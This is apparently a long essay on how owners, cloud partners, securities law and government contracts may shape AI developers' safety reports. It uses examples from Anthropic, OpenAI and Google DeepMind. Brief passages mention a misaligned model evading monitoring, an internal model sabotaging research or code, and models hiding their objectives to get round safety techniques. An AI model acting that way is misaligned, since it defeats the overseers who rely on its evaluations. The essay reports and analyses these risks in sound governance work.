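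Four companies with different owners have made a similar retreat, which competition explains better than pressure from any single investor. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its own change. The retreat may make some reports franker. A pledge to stop work if a model crosses a threshold gives staff a strong reason not to find that it has, and that reason weakens when the company drops the pledge.

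### Reading an unclear result

Few thresholds are numerical. Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, depends on whether the model's help would be significant, and someone has to decide what counts as significant when test results are mixed. A developer under pressure could decide every doubtful case in its own favour, and the report would still read like ordinary expert judgement.

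A careful reader might notice a conclusion that doesn't fit the report's numbers, or a standard that has changed since the previous system card. But readers don't see the drafts or learn which staff disagreed, so it matters who makes the final decision. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for allowing its leadership to override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on these risks. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives. These arrangements make it possible to overrule an unwelcome reading of the evidence, but they don't show that anyone has done so.

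### Review by people who did not run the tests

Before publication, a draft may also go to lawyers, security staff and communications staff. Lawyers worry about sentences that a claimant could quote in court, and communications staff worry about headlines. They might replace a strong adjective with a milder one or move a bad result from the summary to page 150. Readers of the published report cannot see that these changes were made, so evidence about this step comes mostly from employees, and the known cases concern research papers rather than safety reports.

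In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said the stricter vetting was meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. These rules could be ordinary commercial secrecy, since a company that publishes a better training method lets its rivals use it.

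Some of the researchers made the more serious allegation that the laboratory had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Suppressing unflattering results about its own models would be selective disclosure, which means publishing true findings that favour the publisher and leaving out those that do not. If the account is right, the company must also have had other motives, because suppressing criticism of OpenAI would not improve the reputation of Google's models.

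In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. At least two members of its economic research team had left, including the economist Tom Cunningham, who resigned in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

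OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). A broader scope would not by itself stop anyone from publishing bad news, but the team's place in the company partly supports the complaint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Aaron Chatterji, the chief economist who runs the research, reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for damage control. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

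The economists had belonged to a group led by Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage also said the limits on publishing had become too much, but gave a milder explanation: OpenAI was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every subject Brundage cared about. Such review can reduce the research a company publishes even if no one orders a particular finding removed.

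Most of the evidence in both cases consists of statements by employees, many of them anonymous. It concerns scientific and economic papers, not system cards, and none of it links the pressure to an investor, a cloud partner or a government. The companies had their own commercial reasons to keep quiet. Still, a company that filters its economists' findings could also filter its safety testers' findings.

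### What a developer may have good reason to leave out

Some omissions protect the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines such omissions for models that developers use inside their own companies to write code, run evaluations and help build the next model. A detailed description of how a company monitors such a model could show an attacker, or a misaligned model, how to evade the monitoring. Figures on how much computing power goes to internal research would reveal the company's strategy and might push competitors to speed up.

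The same researchers acknowledge that developers may also withhold information for a less respectable reason, to avoid publishing evidence that their safeguards are weak. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a security weakness or an embarrassment. But they can at least see where something is missing, which they can't do when a sentence is deleted before publication.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish a summary and show the sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted outsider. Anthropic has already done something similar by sharing internal material with METR, an independent evaluator, for a review of one of its risk reports. For the public summary, the researchers gave priority to four pieces of information:

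- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- which safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

The paper proposes what developers should disclose but doesn't count what they disclose now, so it can't show how complete current reports are. It cites some examples of openness. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic reported that its staff estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview.

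Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a published report leaves a record that others can later use against them. That seems optimistic, because the record deters a developer only if outsiders eventually learn what happened, and the researchers themselves say that reports on internal use are hard to verify. They also mention that demanding more disclosure may lead a company to examine itself less closely, since it would have to publish whatever it finds.

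### Timing, and a claim traced back

A late report is easier to detect than almost any other change, because the model and the report both have public release dates. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025, and an AI governance expert told Fortune that the report was "meager" and "worrisome". That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges, Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. A delay can make a report less effective even if its text is unchanged, because customers have already started using the model.

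Rushed testing is harder to see. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024). If a system card lists the tests but not the days spent on them, readers can't tell from it that the testing was rushed.

Timing also affects how much weight to give a simple-sounding claim, such as that outside experts tested a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute praised OpenAI's "strong external testing" and ranked it first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with a variety of outside testers.

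This claim needs qualifying because OpenAI offers these testers payment, which limits their independence to some degree. OpenAI has also disclosed that the outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", though its wording doesn't indicate how long that period lasted. Outsiders had therefore examined the model before the public received it, but by then OpenAI's own staff had already been using it widely. If the model had been prone to sabotaging the company's research or weakening its code, it could have done so before the outside testers finished.

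So the claim is true if "release" means public release, but misleading if a reader assumes that testing came before all serious use. None of the other eight companies disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so marking OpenAI down for disclosing this would reward companies that did not. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has disclosed a related safeguard, a 24-hour period of alignment testing before it put Claude Mythos Preview into wide internal use.

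### How complete the reports are

Two indexes compare developers' disclosures, though both measure more than safety reports. For one, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts grade the companies in the areas they know best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The institute then averages the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. The Summer 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June.

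| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The three leading companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risk. But the information-sharing grade covers matters such as signing voluntary commitments and taking positions on legislation, so a high grade doesn't mean a company's system cards are complete. Reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

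The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public documents and that only five of the nine companies answered its survey, so it can't always distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. It also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. That assumption is the main weakness for studying influence, because a company that skilfully softened its safety report would probably get a better grade.

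Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This could make the grades harsher overall, but it does less to explain why one company ranks above another. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself that let customers download and adapt their models, because those customers can add their own safety controls.

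*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from the data used to train a model to its effects on the economy. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Those two companies shared nothing about their models' risks or what they had done to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

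Most companies published plenty of evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions may do well from memorization, so a good score on a safety test might not predict how it will behave in new situations.

The average fell partly because the researchers replaced or tightened many indicators between the two editions. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the 13, including Anthropic. Companies that put more effort into the process scored higher. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Kevin Klyman,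 who co-wrote the index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. The models in the index, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, are now several generations old.

The Stanford results don't suggest that companies that depend on outside money always disclose little. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very high one.

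## Private ownership: founders, investors and cloud partners

The businessmen who bought Hungarian newspapers could choose the editors, and an owner who chooses the editor seldom needs to discuss individual articles. Owners of AI developers have similar power over the people who write and approve safety reports. Cloud partners have additional leverage because only a few companies can supply computing power on the scale a developer needs. There is no documented case of an investor or cloud partner altering a safety report, but the public record does show who could try and what might stop them.

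### How an owner could affect a report

The simplest way for an owner to shape a safety report is to choose the people responsible for it. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive decides who runs the safety tests and who approves the report. An owner who picks managers with a relaxed view of risk settles many doubtful cases in advance, without seeing a test result.

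Owners can also influence staff through pay, since AI developers pay employees partly in shares. A tester deciding how to describe a model's deceptive behaviour may own shares that would lose value if the description frightened customers. In May 2024 Vox reported a more direct use of shares at OpenAI, where departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition. This example involved pressure from managers rather than an outside investor, and it concerned former staff's public statements rather than a system card. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

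Owners can also influence a developer through its need for money and computing power. A developer that spends more than it earns has to keep raising funds, so an investor can attach conditions to the next funding round or decline to take part. A supplier of computing power can likewise attach conditions to the next contract or refuse to sign it.

Staff may also guess what an owner wants and soften a report's wording without being asked, much as Hungarian state television seems to have changed its tone after the 2026 election.

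Several of these pressures combined in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent, which had full legal control, dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor and the main supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the dismissal had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute had several causes and was not about a safety report, although Altman had earlier objected to an academic paper in which one of the directors, Helen Toner, compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Legal control did little to help the board uphold its decision when others could offer the staff jobs, money and computing power elsewhere.

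### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A company must publish a registration document, called an S-1, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out an unusual division of votes.

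| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
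| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing, which says that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". A hedge fund that wanted Anthropic to stop publishing gloomy system cards could not vote in directors who agreed with it. It could still sell its shares, and a falling price would hurt everyone at the company who owns some.

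Because their Class N shares are non-voting, Amazon and Google cannot vote in Anthropic's board elections, which would be the most obvious way for a cloud partner to choose managers. The share terms do not affect what the two companies charge Anthropic for computing power or how much of it they provide.

The founders' share protects the company from outsiders by concentrating power in insiders. It carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares Anthropic issues later, and it lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Under the company's safety policy, risk reports need final approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The chief executive, Dario Amodei,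 is one of the seven founders, so a leading owner approves the reports as part of his job.

Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, which would make each holding worth $17 billion to $19 billion. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $3.5 billion. The pledge weakens but doesn't remove the personal motive to protect the share price. A founder who cares about the causes receiving the other 80% also wants that gift to be worth a lot.

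When the company listed, its employees gained a more immediate interest in the share price. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Those who kept the rest could now see how much money they lost when the company had a bad week, which had been difficult while the shares were private and hard to price.

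Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that this status could lead some investors to value the shares less. It gives directors a legal defence if they publish a finding that reduces sales. It puts much less pressure on them to publish such a finding, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two.

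### The trust as an editorial firewall

Newspapers have long tried to separate ownership from content with an editorial firewall. When Rupert Murdoch bought The Times of London in 1981, the terms of the sale required independent directors to approve the appointment and dismissal of editors. About a year later, the editor, Harold Evans, resigned under pressure from Murdoch. When Murdoch's News Corporation bought the Wall Street Journal in 2007, a special committee received a similar veto over the dismissal of its managing editor, Marcus Brauchli. Brauchli left within months, and the committee heard about it only after he had agreed to go. Because both editors resigned rather than being dismissed, neither veto came into play.

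Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more formal power than those committees had. It elects most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, and its power has no expiry date. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, and the trust's own share pays nothing. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health organisation. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

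But the trust is further removed from the text than a newspaper's firewall is. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it before sharing the report and their decision with the board and the trust. The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. That exception is well chosen, because a company under commercial pressure would find the argument tempting.

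The trust has more control over who checks the report. Anthropic needs its approval to select outside reviewers, and has to arrange an outside review of all or part of a report if the trust asks for one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted version, so many people would know if the published one left out something important, although most of them presumably own shares.

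Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, has questioned how much influence the trust has. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but Kingston's answer to whether the trust truly elects a majority was "kinda". Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge in February, a change that a board member described as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The trust's appointees were not yet a majority then, so the episode is a poor test of what they would do now.

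The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The first point is more serious for safety reports, because the trust's independence rests on its members having no financial stake, while the people who can overrule it have a large one.

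### OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls it. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the operating company and Microsoft about 27%, though later funding rounds will have diluted both stakes. The foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the reorganisation plan and obtained conditions on safety. The directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

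This rule is stricter than the balancing required of an ordinary public benefit corporation. But OpenAI's arrangement is weaker than Anthropic's in another respect. The foundation's wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, so it has more to give to charity when the company is worth more, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a higher share price. When OpenAI reorganised, the foundation's board also had nearly the same members as the board of the company it was supposed to oversee.

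Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is the clearest example of money depending on a technical judgement about a model, in this case whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been built, and Microsoft would have no rights to the technology that came after. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition, a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors, which a safety evaluation could not measure.

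The October 2025 agreement took the decision about whether OpenAI had reached AGI away from the board. If OpenAI declared that it had, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in either case.

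If the panel said yes, OpenAI would therefore have kept money it would otherwise have paid Microsoft. A system card reporting that a new model could do most professional work would have been useful evidence for OpenAI. The contract gave OpenAI a reason to exaggerate what its models could do, and Microsoft a reason to prefer modest claims. Media capture usually leads to silence, but an owner's money can lead a safety report to either overstate or understate what a model can do.

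The panel addressed this by giving the decision to people outside both companies, but it applied only to a single declaration, not to the ordinary test results that would support it. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again so that OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Declaring AGI would therefore no longer save OpenAI that money.

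### A dominant owner and a parent company

Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI. Musk controls SpaceX and directs xAI, so the largest owner has direct control over the safety report, and no outside investor could easily insist on a fuller one. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F, but Musk's control alone can't explain the grade, since Mistral and DeepSeek have quite different owners and also got an F.

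Google DeepMind is a division of a listed company and has no shareholders of its own. Its managers answer to executives who also run search, advertising and cloud businesses. Those executives can change publication rules internally, and the laboratory's scientists said this happened in 2025. An outsider would find it hard to tell where the owner's influence begins. However, Google has so much other income that a damaging system card would cost it proportionately less than a company that sells little besides AI models.

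### Cloud partners as shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the figure from the company's first amendment to its S-1, of 2 November. Revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of sales. That comparison may overstate the burden, because the payments are spread over up to two decades and revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

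Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, $6.8 billion more than it had reported a week earlier. Google also owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it through its Gemini models. Google therefore has conflicting interests in Claude's system cards, because an alarming one could reduce its cloud income and the value of its stake but send customers to Gemini. Amazon, the other large partner, also owns shares, supplies computing power and develops models. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and still had $15 billion left to provide under a funding facility. This gives Amazon a reason to want reassuring reports, though no evidence has emerged that it has asked for any.

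Cloud partners can reward a developer through ordinary business, as Italian governments could reward FIAT. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and blamed this partly on $5 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. Getting a long contract sooner, or moving up the queue for new chips, could be worth billions to a developer. The favour would look like routine scheduling, so τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model, would be low.

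The size of the commitments also constrains the supplier, because a cloud company that builds data centres for one customer can't easily threaten to cut that customer off. Google's share is less than a seventh of the total, and Anthropic buys from Amazon and Microsoft as well. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Competing suppliers give a developer some protection, since it can take its business elsewhere, but they give less if they all own shares in it and prefer good news.

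Investors' threats to withhold money look less effective. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it before the listing brought in more. A company with that much cash can do without more money from any single investor, though it would find it much harder to do without a supplier's chips.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic may redact material from a public risk report to meet contractual obligations to third parties. A cloud contract with a strict confidentiality term could therefore keep, for example, a weakness in a data centre's security out of the public version. Anthropic has to disclose each redaction, so readers would know that something had been removed, and it aims to give a brief reason. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. An outside reviewer would normally see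 the redacted passage, although the policy allows redactions in the reviewer's version too when the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires them.

The best-known case of a cloud partner bypassing a safety process involves a product test rather than a safety report. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine that used the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India, without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. A partner that can deploy a model before a joint board approves it can bypass safety checks without influencing the later report.

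### What securities law punishes

Owners who want good news face a legal risk if they get it by misleading other investors. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration document contains a false statement on an important matter, or omits a fact needed to keep its statements from misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Twenty-two banks underwrote Anthropic's offering, and each had a reason to check whether its safety claims were true. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has not passed judgement on the accuracy of Anthropic's prospectus, as the prospectus has to state on its cover.

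A separate anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers misleading statements made anywhere in connection with buying or selling shares, so it could cover a system card that investors relied on. The rule also applies to private companies that sell shares, though a claimant must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

The SEC has used this kind of law against a manufacturer's statements about the safety of its own product. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing issued a press release that selected facts pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance from an official report, and called the aircraft as safe as any that had ever flown. An internal review had already found that the plane's flight-control system posed a safety problem that needed fixing. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the SEC's charges of misleading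 investors, without admitting or denying them, but by then the two crashes had killed 346 people. Critics fear that AI developers' safety reports will be similarly selective about the dangers of their products.

Securities law protects investors, so it covers only facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may not cover a danger that would fall mainly on the public. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that, under a central part of Rule 10b-5, investors can't sue over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that dropped an embarrassing test from its system card might therefore avoid liability if it never claimed to list every test. Lawyers could conclude that a shorter, vaguer report contains less to sue over, so the listing could make Anthropic's system cards less informative even as it makes them more accurate.

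In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) are more confident in financial disclosure rules, which they argue are among the few proven checks on corporate behaviour. They also argue that public benefit structures like Anthropic's serve in practice as "accountability shields". They want the SEC to define which AI incidents companies must report promptly, such as major model failures or significant changes to safeguards. They also wrote that stories of a runaway superintelligence have no place in corporate filings, though Anthropic included one in its prospectus a year later.

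### The same dangers in two kinds of document

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with threats to the business. The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

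The safety documents treat the same subject more narrowly. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The warnings Nolan quotes from the prospectus are much broader and describe how bad things could get, but they don't include an estimate of how likely that is. The warnings are consistent with the "low" rating, since a risk can be low today and still be catastrophic if it materialises.

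The two kinds of document came closest to conflict over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy has a threshold for this, and one way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, effective computing power would grow ninefold a year at the normal rate and 81-fold at double the rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help.

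Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the company's statements on the subject over the autumn.

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic told readers |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had in fact missed one until afterwards in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
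| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two statements, a day apart, can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But someone who read only the system card would have got the less alarming answer. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so two days later the news was still available mainly to people who read amendments to securities filings.

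Securities law offers a likely explanation. If Anthropic had decided that it had crossed a major safety threshold and then sold $81 billion of shares without mentioning it, buyers could have sued. The same legal risk could also explain why Anthropic changed its wording on 2 November to say that something had happened rather than that it might, since American courts have sometimes found it misleading to call a risk hypothetical after it has come true. Anthropic has not said why it made the change. If this explanation is right, the prospect of outside shareholders led to a safety disclosure sooner than the company's own safety documents did, which is the opposite of capture.

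However, the disclosure was not plainly against Anthropic's interest, since investors may be pleased to hear that a company's AI is making its research much faster. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic presents having AI improve AI as the core of its business plan and tells investors that it would lose to rivals without it. The finding that triggers extra safety measures is therefore also a selling point. Anthropic left out which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them and when. Those details would help readers judge both the danger and the opportunity. METR, which had seen the unredacted August risk report, thought the public version understated the acceleration.

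Nolan, in Fortune, calls the warnings perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company about to go public. That description suggests the filing is candid, as does Amodei's behaviour that autumn. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, while preparing the largest share sale in history, the chief executive published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. If he had cared only about the share price, he would probably have kept quiet until December.

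Mowshowitz read the same document and thought it played the danger down "quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Anthropic also says little about how much profit it would give up for safety. The statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is mild compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

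Readers are judging the filing by different standards. It is extraordinarily frank for a prospectus but rather muted for a company whose leaders talk about extinction. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, because a warning is a defence if the danger materialises, so the number of warnings is weak evidence of candour. The tone is better evidence. If Mowshowitz is right about it, Anthropic described its work more calmly to investors than it does to other audiences. That would be consistent with writers anticipating how owners would react, without anyone giving an order. It would be equally consistent with lawyers using the usual style of a prospectus.

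### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed its own S-1. It said the listing might take a while because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. CBS News put the company's value at $852 billion. In September OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was prioritizing safety as concern grew over the pace of AI development. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that by late October observers expected OpenAI to list in 2027.

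The safety explanation is plausible because a private company has no daily share price, so its managers can delay a model or publish a worrying result without an immediate market reaction. But the June statement shows that OpenAI already had other reasons to wait, which it did not specify. Staying private also spares the company a public prospectus, the regular reports that follow, and the strict liability attached to a registration document. Its existing investors, including Microsoft, keep their influence, and outsiders learn less about those investors' terms.

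The delay also allows a rough version of the before-and-after test that Szeidl and Szucs ran on Hungarian newspapers. Anthropic's relationship with its investors changed abruptly on 19 November, while OpenAI's did not, so researchers could compare the two companies' system cards from before and after that date. But OpenAI's staff may already be writing with the company's own listing in mind, which would weaken the comparison.

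## Government money: contracts and exclusion from them

Governments are customers of AI developers and can stop buying from them. In 2026 the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal business after the company refused to drop two limits on the military use of its models. The dispute has left more public documents than any other case of a patron punishing a developer. They describe pressure on the terms of a contract and, in the view of one of the two courts that ruled on the dispute, on the company's public statements, but they don't describe pressure on a safety report.

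### How money disciplines without orders

A government can influence many newspapers by withdrawing its advertising from one that criticizes it, as in Hungary. This works only if other editors hear about the punishment and doubt that the law would protect them. According to Dragomir, a 2025 survey of eight EU countries found none that adequately regulated state advertising.

In Turkey, most of the money at stake comes from media owners' government contracts in other industries, so an owner can lose a contract for a power station over a headline. Dragomir cites a Reporters Without Borders finding that seven of the ten most important Turkish television owners had ties to Erdoğan's party.

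Owners less friendly to the government ran legal risks. In 2009 Turkey's tax authorities fined the Doğan group, which owned the leading daily Hürriyet, about $2.5 billion after its papers covered a charity fraud case linked to people close to the government. The government called the fine an ordinary tax matter. A state fund created to manage the assets of bankrupt banks also seized media outlets over alleged debts or tax violations and sold them on favourable terms to the government's allies. Doğan sold its media business in 2018 to a group widely seen as close to Erdoğan. Dragomir reports that when an independent Turkish outlet passes to a pro-government owner, its income from state advertising rises sharply.

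AI developers are also exposed indirectly, but through customers who depend on the state. An aircraft maker that writes software with Claude may also sell aircraft to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon tells its suppliers to avoid Claude, Anthropic loses the aircraft maker's business as well, even if its own government contracts are worth little.

### What the contracts are worth

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years, and its full value equalled about two weeks of the company's revenue at the time. Anthropic then grew so fast that a year later the same sum equalled about one day's revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and takes in $200 million in under five hours. The award mattered more to xAI, which, according to Bloomberg,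 expected revenue of about $500 million for all of 2025.

Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply the federal government for $1, presumably hoping for later sales.

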